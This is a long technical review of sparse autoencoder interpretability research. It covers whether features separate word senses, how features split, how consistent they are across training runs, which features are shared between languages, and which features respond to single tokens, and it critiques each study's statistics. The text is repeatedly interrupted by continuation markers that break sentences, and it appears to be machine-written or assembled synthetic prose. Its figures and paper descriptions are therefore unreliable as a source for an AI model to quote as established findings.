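By default, these SAEs were trained on text from WiC itself. WiC has only about 7,500 short pairs, and training ran for 200,000 steps of 8,192 activations each, so the same text must have been reused many times. SAEs trained on general web text had higher recall and lower precision. However, training on WiC can't fully explain the scores, because the public GPT-2 dictionary did about as well.

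They ranked activation functions by F1, with ReLU first, then JumpReLU, then TopK. At layer 4, ReLU scored 0.76, above the word-detector level of 0.67. The best version of JumpReLU scored 0.67, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, almost exactly what a dictionary with no information about senses would score. A TopK dictionary with 384 active features had a lower F1, 0.66, but its recall of 0.62 and precision of 0.69 imply that only 27% of different-meaning pairs shared a top feature. Its accuracy was therefore about 0.67, so it separated senses far better than the JumpReLU dictionary, despite ranking below it on F1. The advantage didn't carry over to layer 6, where the same calculation gives an accuracy of 0.52. ReLU's lead in F1 looks real, but the order of the other two depends on the measure.

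None of these dictionaries was very sparse. The ReLU version averaged 531 active features per token, for an activation of only 768 numbers, and the JumpReLU versions had more than 700. PS-Eval compares only the most active feature, which might respond to the word, its position or the phrase "The … means" while the second or tenth most active feature responds to the sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the feature activations in future.

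They also report that specificity rises from about layer 6 onwards, and is higher for SAEs trained on the output of attention than for those trained on the MLP. They infer that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish meanings. Both inferences are plausible, because attention carries information from the context to a word. But the attention SAE also had a lower F1. A top feature that changed with every context, for any reason, would also produce high specificity and low recall, so high specificity alone doesn't show that the features distinguish meanings.

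### "Space", "save" and "ball"

To see what the top features stood for, Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it makes more likely. The results for "space" are persuasive. In the astronaut sentence, the top feature promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In the sentence about teeth, another feature promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

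The result for "save" is less clear. One context was about saving someone time, and the other was about saving old family photographs in a drawer. The list for the photographs included "Cache" and "Sanctuary", along with fragments such as "eLL" and "TOR". Minegishi and colleagues describe this as the technical sense of saving data, but the sentence isn't about data. "Save" itself was on both lists.

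One context for "ball" was a formal dance and the other was a game. The top feature in the game context promoted "handler" and "player". The top feature in the dance context had seven tokens, including "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine", "park" and "asted". All six can complete a longer word that starts with "ball" (balloons, ballistics, balloon, Ballantine, ballpark and ballasted), so this feature probably responds to the string "ball" and has little to do with dancing. Minegishi and colleagues instead connect "park" with a social gathering. PS-Eval counts the pair as a success because the two top features were different.

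### How well features separate broader categories

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare the full range of a feature's activations instead of only checking which feature is most active. For example, a feature that is always strongly active on sports news and always weakly active on business news would separate the two topics well, but a count of active features would treat it as shared.

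Their score starts with the distribution of a feature's activations on each of $k$ categories, $f_1$ to $f_k$. $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical, because averaging them adds no spread, and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a feature is always either high or low, and is high on 75% of texts in one of two categories and 25% in the other. Then $H(M)$ is 1 bit and each $H(f_i)$ is 0.81 bits, so $D$ is about 0.43. A fairly modest score can therefore reflect a considerable difference.

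Fereidouni and colleagues averaged $D$ over all the neurons or features in a layer. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

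SAE features scored higher than ordinary neurons on every dataset, and the larger dictionary scored higher than the smaller one. Part of the gain may come from sparsity, because any feature that is active on only one category scores 1 by definition. A feature for the string "goalless" would score 1 on news topics if the string occurred only in football reports. Ordinary neurons are active nearly all the time, so they rarely score 1 this way.

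An intervention by Fereidouni and colleagues gives some independent support. They tried to remove one category from the model without affecting the others, by weakening each activation according to how likely it was to come from that category. This was more selective with SAE features than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant units off completely, SAE features were more selective in only 19 of 40, so their advantage depends on using the strength of the activation.

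None of the five datasets tests word senses. A feature could separate nouns from verbs perfectly and still respond identically to the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money.

### Tests on text with labelled senses

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, selected 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text that annotators tagged with WordNet senses. Each word had two clearly different senses, with an average of about ten sentences per sense. They counted a feature as active for a word if it responded to more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called it sense-blind if it responded to both senses and its average activation differed between them by less than half a standard deviation.

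In public SAEs for GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the layer. For the larger Pythia 410M, the range was 19% to 36%. At layer 8 of GPT-2, a dictionary with 32,000 features had about 19 active features per word, of which 2.7 were sense-blind.

This result is more encouraging than PS-Eval's, since most of the features active on a word responded differently to its two senses. But that doesn't make them sense features, because a difference of one standard deviation still leaves a lot of overlap, and the topic or grammar of the sentences may explain the difference. The samples are also small, with ten sentences per sense. If activations are roughly normal, more than a quarter of features that don't distinguish the senses would pass the threshold by chance, so the real share of such features could be higher than 18–36%.

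Some sense-blind features are not word detectors, although Ait Hou and Hwa tend to describe them that way. Their main example, feature 5132 at layer 8 of GPT-2, was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature like that can't identify any particular word and must respond to something much more general. Its public label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is wrong under either interpretation.

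Ait Hou and Hwa compared how much the activity of individual neurons overlaps between two sentences that share a word but not a meaning, and between two that share a meaning but not a word. The advantage of the shared word, as a fraction of the full range of overlap, fell from 0.74 at the first layer of GPT-2 to 0.29 at the last. This supports the idea that deeper layers separate meanings better. Unlike specificity, this measure wouldn't improve just because activity became more random.

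A small group of features can identify a sense even if no single feature does so reliably. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Readout Prism* with CoarseWSD-20, a benchmark of 20 words with broad, clearly distinct senses. They trained an SAE on the rows of a model's output matrix rather than on the model's activations. Each row is a fixed vector that the model uses to score one possible next token. "Bug" has a single row for all its senses, much like the single vector for "tie" in Arora and colleagues' work. The SAE divides this row into several directions. In a text about software, the model's current state lines up more with some of these directions than with others, so those directions contribute more to the score for "bug".

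For each sense, He and colleagues picked the eight features whose contributions in training examples differed most from those for the word's other senses. They assigned each new context to the sense whose eight features had the largest total:

| Average accuracy across senses (%) | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | R1-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Eight features, shuffled sense labels | 40.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
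| All feature contributions | 94.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| The model's full state | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.0 |

The model's state therefore contains nearly all the information needed to choose the sense. A few features capture most of that information, but the method needed labelled examples to find them. The insect and software senses of "bug" occur in texts on different subjects, so topic features might be enough to tell them apart.

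Changing how an SAE is trained can separate some senses that an ordinary SAE merges. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a standard SAE for GPT-2 large that used one feature for "too" meaning both "excessively" and "also", and another for "let" in both "Let's go" and the sense of permission. A second version, trained with a penalty on features that a small set of shared directions could reconstruct, had separate features for these uses. On Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE merged edible cookies with web cookies, and the new method separated them. These are selected examples, and the average improvement was small. On a test of how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, the mean score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of matched features improved.

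Even when features separate a word's senses, one sense can have several features. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026), which uses SAE features for document search, reports features that distinguish the financial "bank" from the surname "Banks", but several of them cover the same aspect of "bank".

### How finely features divide a meaning

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature, as often happens when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for question marks, full stops and commas. Each of these is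 easy to interpret, but the larger dictionary has no feature for punctuation in general.

The SAE loss explains why this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation for "space" in the sense of a gap has a shared part of length 4 and a perpendicular part of length 3. The perpendicular part points one way in texts about teeth and the opposite way in texts about parking. The sparsity weight $\lambda$ is 1.

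| Dictionary | Squared error | Sum of active features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for gaps | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| One feature for gaps in teeth, one for parking spaces | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One feature for gaps, plus one for each topic | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |

The second dictionary has the lowest loss because one feature pointing at the activation, with length $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$, adds less to the loss than two features that sum to it. The third would be more useful to someone looking for the gap sense, since it keeps a feature for that sense and records the topic separately. Minimizing the loss favors dropping this general feature once the dictionary has room for the specific ones.

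The same argument applies to front teeth and back teeth, and so on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple dataset on which a random dictionary with 1,000 features has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies of concepts. However, *Learning Multi-Level Features* cites an estimate that when an SAE doubles in size, about a third of the larger SAE's features represent something new, and the rest resemble features the smaller one already had.

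*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tested whether features stop splitting as dictionaries grow, using transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict what a part of the model will output. Between dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. With a method that breaks up the model's weights instead of its activations, the number of components levelled off at 6,500–7,000, however many were allowed. The continued splitting may therefore come from how researchers train activation dictionaries rather than from the model having endlessly many concepts.

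There is also some evidence of a limit to the number of features an SAE learns. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studied small networks trained on an artificial task with a known maximum number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing at every size tested if the penalty was weak. A language model has no known correct number of features, so it is harder to tell which penalty is strong enough.

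Lexicographers can split senses to suit their readers, but an SAE's divisions depend on its size, its sparsity penalty and how often each use appears in the training text. Dictionaries for people can also list narrow senses under a broader one. Grindrod points out that an SAE's dictionary, by contrast, is flat and gives little information about how its features are related. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to preserve broad features by training nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has to reconstruct the model's activations on its own.

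Splitting features further doesn't necessarily separate senses better. Ait Hou and Hwa found almost the same share of sense-blind features in dictionaries with 32,000 and 128,000 features. At layer 8 the share was higher in the larger dictionary, 22.4% against 17.7%. The extra features must often divide words by something other than sense. Splitting also affects the two basic tests in opposite ways. Narrower features are less likely to be active on both senses of a word, which helps with discrimination, but they are more likely to miss some uses of a single sense.

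### Whether retraining gives the same features

An SAE starts from random values, so training it twice on the same data can produce two different dictionaries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measure how similar two dictionaries are by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest overall similarity. They then average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, so a score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical.

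Song and colleagues found an average consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia 160M. This is much higher than earlier work suggested. In one study they cite, as few as 30% of the features overlapped. But they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical public SAE would achieve.

Mean similarity also differed greatly between common and rare features. It was 0.96 for features active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens and 0.51 for those active fewer than 2.4 times per million. A feature for one uncommon sense of one word would probably be near the rare end, and so among the features least likely to reappear.

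Features with similar directions usually had similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how closely the automatic descriptions of paired features matched. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

A dictionary can be accurate even if its features differ between training runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on an artificial dataset with 80 true directions. The best matches to the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between separate runs was only 0.77. Because there were more features than directions, several features could represent the same direction about equally well, and each run learned a different selection.

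The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference feature with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For one type of TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features recovered rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far less data, so a low error doesn't show that training has settled on a stable set of features. In one weak match, a feature for the word "average" was paired with one for mathematical formatting.

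Ghosh and colleagues also describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that features which change between runs tend to lie in groups, and that each group covers much the same space in every run. Two SAEs could then preserve the same difference between senses but divide it among different features. A test that combines several features, like the one by He and colleagues, could still detect that difference, but a test that follows one feature would miss it.

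## Whether one feature follows a meaning across different wordings

The invariance test checks whether a feature stays active when the same meaning is expressed in different words, whereas PS-Eval and similar tests change the meaning of a single word. It has produced the most striking evidence that features track meanings. Some features are active on translations, descriptions or pictures that have no string in common. Such a feature can't be detecting just one string, but it could still respond to a list of strings, such as "small" and its translations, or to a topic.

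Suppose a feature is active on both "small" and the French "petit". Four readings of the feature make different predictions about new sentences:

| Sentence | The string "small" | A list of translations of "small" | The topic of size | The meaning "small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The box is small." | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| "Le carton est petit." | Silent | Active | Active | Active |
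| "The box would fit in a thimble." | Silent | Silent | Active | Active |
| "The box would fill a warehouse." | Silent | Silent | Active | Silent |

The French sentence rules out only the possibility that the feature responds to a single string. The thimble sentence tests whether it responds to a list of words, since the sentence contains none of the usual words for "small", and the warehouse sentence tests whether it responds to a topic. The description should also be unusual, because on familiar text a feature that responds to a long enough list of words and stock phrases would behave just like one that responds to a meaning.

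### Features shared between languages

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. The most famous of these was labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". A feature that responds to photographs of the bridge can't be detecting only a text string, but it may be detecting the topic that the photographs share with articles about the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* also points out that the label fits only the feature's strongest activations, and that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

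*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examines features in CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and scores each feature by how strongly images or text dominate it. A feature that responds to both is less surprising in CLIP than in Claude, because CLIP's training directly rewards matching a picture with its caption.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more systematic study, in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and they led to a concept of largeness that the model expressed in the language of the question. These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of several layers.

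The research behind that article also compared whole paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

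Comparing paragraphs is a loose test, because a feature counts as shared if it is active anywhere in both. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that the overlap grew with the length of the text and worried that accidental activations might be inflating it, so they compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then only the last. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first in translated pairs, but less in unrelated pairs. Accidental activations would not produce this pattern, and Jermyn and Gurnee infer that the model's representation of the text becomes richer as it processes more of it.

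But topic features would produce it too. By the end of a paragraph about whales, the features for whales should be active in both languages. Two unrelated paragraphs might begin similarly but have different topics by the end.

### Changing script, language and wording separately

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) has the most careful controls. Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change a sentence's script without changing anything else. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them.

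Karne compared the Gemma 3 27B SAE features active on the last token of each sentence. These SAEs use roughly 10 to 20 features per token, so the last column of the table shows how many features two sentences would share at each score if each had 15.

| What differs | Sentences compared | Mean Jaccard index | Shared features out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 13 |
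| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 12 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian | 0.50 | 10 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 8 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 3 |

These are averages over all 62 layers. The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The general pattern also held in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

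This is stronger evidence than a comparison of paragraphs because it uses the last token. That token is probably a full stop in most of the sentences, and a simple detector for "small" and its translations would not activate there. So the features that two versions share must mostly reflect something about the sentence as a whole.

The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 may not be due to meaning, because the unrelated sentence also differs from the original in topic and often in grammar. A translated pair usually has the same tense, the same number of people and the same kind of ending, such as the close of a quotation. Karne's design has no comparison that separates the effects of meaning, topic and grammar.

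Karne also followed individual features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. If such a feature tracks the content, it should also be active on the Serbian version. At some layers, the features were inactive on the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings. They were also inactive on Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin Serbian, although the words were the same. The results were similar when Karne included features whose labels did not describe content.

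The figure of four is an upper limit, because Karne chose the features for responding to English and Russian, which favors rewordings in those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. Some of the misses may also have occurred because the model failed to extract the meaning, so the feature couldn't respond to it. Still, a feature with a list of forms learned mainly from common languages would behave the same way, and anyone who used it to monitor Serbian text would miss cases that it caught in English.

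### Where the shared features are, and whether the model uses them

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, so that they could vary the mixture. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

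Here $p_l$ is the share of the texts activating the feature that are in language $l$. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two languages scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. A model trained with no English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so shared features are not just English features reused for other languages. In a 4-layer model, all the layers scored about the same.

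A high score is weak evidence about meaning, because Harrasse and colleagues did not need translations to calculate it. A feature for the first token of any text would score 1. They also found features that connected the Arabic "qalb", meaning "heart", with an older sense of "change". Both are written with the consonants q-l-b, so a feature for the string could also connect them, although Harrasse and colleagues concluded that the model had recovered a deep historical link.

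Features shared across languages may be a small part of a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 503 such features among 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B, although that count depends on the selection method and isn't an estimate of how many meanings the languages share. Suppressing the features common to all 15 languages in the study worsened the model's predictions by a similar amount in each language.

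Ordinary neurons can also encode concepts shared across languages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons. Hundreds of them strongly encoded which language was in use, and tens encoded information such as the meaning of the word in the question, regardless of language. A response to the same meaning across languages is therefore evidence about the model, but by itself gives little reason to prefer SAE features to neurons.

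A feature can also be active on two translations without affecting what the model does. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested this with passages that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a successful translation of a different passage.

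When the successful run was a translation into English, copying at layers 15 and 16 switched most outputs to English, but the control did this just as well. From layer 17 onwards, the activation from the same passage worked better than the control, so it must have carried information specific to the content. Qian and Scherrer then removed the part of the activation that came from passage-specific features, defined as those active in fewer than 90% of the passages. This improved the translations at layer 16, but lowered their quality by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale at layer 17 and by 18.5 points at layer 28.

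The timing suggests that the model uses these features to carry content. But Qian and Scherrer removed them as a group, so the result doesn't show that any one of them represents a single meaning. Removing the same amount from randomly chosen active features did even more damage at every layer, presumably because the model needed some of those features for other purposes.

They found a similar change at layer 17 in a multiple-choice reading test. When they copied the activation from a language in which the model had answered correctly, accuracy was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, against 26% for the control. This is weaker evidence for shared meaning than it seems, because the activation came from the token just before the answer. It might contain little more than the letter of the correct option, which is the same string in every language.

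The same study shows that a dictionary can miss a distinction that affects the model's output. Copying a whole activation made 76–97% of outputs English in the relevant tests. Editing the features that Qian and Scherrer had selected for language left the figure at 0–5%, no higher than without the edit. They tried two dictionary sizes and several ways of choosing features. Failing to find a feature for a meaning is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

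### Descriptions that never name the class

Translation keeps the context as well as the meaning, so describing something without its usual word is a useful alternative. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained SAEs on texts that expressed a class without naming it, such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity" for "Apple". They trained a separate SAE for each attention head, a unit that passes information between tokens.

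They then gave the model the class word, which the SAEs had never seen in training, and listed its 32 most active features. They compared these with the 32 features that were active most often on the texts for that class:

| Class word | Features in both lists, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Mammals | 15 |
| Birds | 22 |
| Fish | 23 |
| Reptiles | 25 |

This is evidence against the feature being a list of strings, because the SAE can't have learned to put the class word on that list, but it isn't decisive. The paper's appendix describes the animal texts as species names, in which case the test compared "bird" with names such as "sparrow" rather than with full descriptions. If the names included any like "swordfish", part of the data also contained the class word "fish".

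More seriously, Saurez and colleagues do not report how many features "bird" shares with the texts about fish. Features for animals in general would appear in both lists for every class. If "bird" also shared 20 features with the fish texts, the 22 it shares with the bird texts would be little evidence of features specific to birds.

Two of their other results partly fill this gap. Using the model's activations without an SAE, they found that animal class words were closer to their own class than to the others in 97.6% of Llama 3 8B's attention heads. They also used SAE features to assign each text to the nearest class word. In the best head, this was right for 92% of the animal texts, compared with 17% for guessing among six classes. So the features contain information about the class, but 92% is the best result from more than a thousand heads. The best head in GPT-2 small was right for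 only 27% of the animal texts, and the best head in Llama was right for only 38% of emotional sentences.

The vector for a class word can also match more than one meaning. In a classification test that combined fruits and companies, Saurez and colleagues used one vector for "Apple" to represent both the fruit and the company. Accuracy was 69%, slightly better than the 65.7% they got with separate vectors for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". They conclude that the word's vector contains both meanings. It could therefore pass an invariance test by recognising descriptions of either meaning, without distinguishing between the two.

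### Searching documents by feature

Document search is a practical test of the same ability. Someone who searches for "car" may want a page that uses only "automobile", and someone who searches for "spring" may mean the season or a mattress part. The search model SPLADE represents each query and document as a weighted list of vocabulary entries, including related words that the text doesn't contain. It looks for documents whose entries match the query's. *From Tokens to Concepts* replaces the vocabulary with 65,536 SAE features and then fine-tunes the model for search.

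The accuracy columns below use a different measure for each test set, and higher is better. The last column gives the average number of entries that a query and a document share, and searching takes less computation when this number is lower.

| Entries | MS MARCO | TREC-DL | LoTTE | Entries in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vocabulary | 37.7 | 72.0 | 68.9 | 1.47 |
| Ordinary vocabulary, at most 8 entries per token | 37.5 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 0.67 |
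| SAE features, at most 8 per token | 37.6 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 0.67 |
| Random starting directions, at most 8 per token | 36.8 | 71.6 | 68.2 | 1.16 |

Searching with SAE features is about as accurate as searching with ordinary vocabulary and takes less than half the computation. But ordinary vocabulary takes just as little computation when it has the same limit of eight entries, so the saving comes from the limit. We might have expected a clear gain in accuracy if features had solved the problem of synonyms and ambiguous words, but accuracy did not clearly improve.

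The bottom row is a control whose entries started as random directions. They did almost as well after fine-tuning, which suggests that the search training can build useful entries from almost any starting point. Good search results are therefore weak evidence of what the features meant before that training.

Most of the examples suggest that these features follow topics. *From Tokens to Concepts* classifies a feature as covering synonyms if it is associated with several different vocabulary entries. One such feature covers "moon", "mars", "orbit" and "astronaut", and another covers "boil", "microwave" and "pork". The words in each group occur in the same texts but aren't interchangeable. A feature like this helps a search engine find pages about a topic such as astronomy, but it would fail the warehouse test.

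The examples of ambiguous words have a simpler explanation, since detectors for the singular and plural strings would give the same results. One feature covers "spring" as a season, while another covers both the town of Bonita Springs and the box springs of a mattress. The second feature combines two senses, and its examples share the plural "springs". The split between the financial "bank" and the surname "Banks" also matches the difference in spelling, since the surname feature also covers the Outer Banks, a chain of islands.

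A multilingual version covering seven languages was again about as accurate as ordinary vocabulary, averaging 24.4 against 24.2 on one test set and 47.5 against 47.2 on another. On average, 11.5 of a document's roughly 163 features were active in all seven translations, compared with 8.6 of 180 entries for ordinary vocabulary. Most features in this model therefore depend on the language. This doesn't contradict the higher overlap in Karne's comparison of two languages, because being active in all seven is a much stricter requirement.

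### Keeping the topic and changing the meaning

None of these experiments compares two texts on the same topic with different meanings. For a feature labelled "deception", a suitable pair would be "The seller hid the crack from the buyer" and "The seller showed the crack to the buyer". The topic and grammar are the same, but only the first seller conceals anything. Researchers could translate both sentences and write paraphrases that avoid "hid", such as "The seller put a rug over the crack before the buyer arrived".

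An overall overlap score would not be enough, because features for selling, buyers and cracks should be active on every version. Researchers would need to test whether any single feature is active on every version in which the seller conceals the crack and inactive on every version in which the seller reveals it. They would need to choose the feature using one set of sentences and test it on others, preferably in a language they had not used to choose it. A feature that matches only a list of strings would miss the version with the rug, and a topic feature would also be active when the seller reveals the crack.

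## Features that respond to particular tokens

The simplest alternative to a feature for a meaning is a feature that is active on one string, whatever the string means. Estimates of how common such features are in SAEs for GPT-2 small range from about 0.1% to 45%, mostly because researchers define them differently. A feature for one word can also encode part of what a more general feature represents, and the general feature then fails to activate on that word.

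### Why training favours tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that SAEs learn so many token features partly because some short sequences are far more common than others. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many short sequences occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. SAE training adds up the error over all tokens, so a small improvement on a common sequence can reduce the total more than a large improvement on a rare one. Reducing the error by 0.01 on a million occurrences of "of the" helps as much as reducing it by 1 on 10,000 occurrences of a rarer sequence.

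The other reason is that a token's activation in context resembles the one the model computes for that token alone. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the activations at the end of 38,000 prompts with the activations for single tokens that followed only a start-of-text marker. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token, or the same token with different capitals or spacing. This held even for Gemma 2B, with its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the activation at any layer.

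An SAE can therefore remove much of its error by having an entry for each common token. Consistent with this, a public SAE for GPT-2 small reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones at all three layers that Dooms and Wilhelm examined. But context can still matter a great deal. Even if two activations for "space" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, about 19% of the squared length of each lies outside the direction of the other, and that part could distinguish the two senses.

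### Three counts

Dooms and Wilhelm estimated how many features mainly reconstruct common tokens. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for those dominated by one word. The census by Wang and colleagues instead counted features for concepts.

| | Model and layer | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
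| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small, with a detailed test at layer 8 | Mainly reconstructs a common token, or a common pair | 35–45% for single tokens, almost 70% for pairs |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | One whole word dominates the feature's 20 strongest activations | 364 of 294,912, or 0.12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, layer 21 | At least six of ten strong contexts share a concept that no surface rule fully explains | 172 of 1,000, or 17.2% |

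Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model one token at a time and recorded which features were active at layer 8. They found that 76% of the features responded to at least one token. They used the results to predict which tokens would activate each of these features, and the prediction matched the top token for 39% of them and at least one token for 66%. A minority of features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features tended to have more interesting meanings.

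Activity on an isolated token is weak evidence that a feature responds to the token regardless of its meaning. A feature for spaceflight should be active on "astronaut" by itself. A feature for the outer-space sense might also be active on an isolated "space", if the model defaults to that sense without context. The estimate of 35–45% may include some features for meanings. It also depends on dictionary size. Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in larger dictionaries each responded strongly to fewer tokens.

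They also labelled the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told", "example" or "Ste", and five to a collection of tokens. Another four responded to short sequences, such as the "s" in "20s". The last three depended on wider context or were unclear. One of the collections was "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". These words are close in meaning, so the feature may be responding to their meaning, and a longer list of examples would not settle whether it is.

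Cho and colleagues used a much stricter definition with three conditions:

- The strongest of the 20 activations, $v_1$, must be well above the second strongest, $v_2$, so that the gap $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$ is at least 0.3.
- The same word, ignoring capitals and endings, must fill at least 60% of the 20 places. They call this share purity.
- The token must begin a new word, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

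The reported figure for GPT-2 small is 1.48%, but this comes from dividing the 364 features counted across all 12 layers by the 24,576 features in one layer. Dividing by the 294,912 features in all layers gives 0.12%. The first layer contains 331 of the 364 features, which is 1.35% of its dictionary.

The count changes a lot with the thresholds:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Must begin a word | Features | Share of all features |
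|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% |

The whole-word rule removes 91% of the features that pass the other two conditions. Many of the removed features are probably among the clearest string detectors, because a fragment such as "Ste" has little meaning of its own.

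The gap rule probably excludes many more. A feature that responded equally strongly to every "told" would detect that string perfectly, but its two strongest activations would be equal, so its gap would be 0. Both studies used the same public SAEs for GPT-2 small, yet at layer 8 Dooms and Wilhelm found nine single-token features among the first 21, while Cho and colleagues found one in the whole layer. The 0.12% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many features respond to tokens, because it includes only an unusual kind of token feature.

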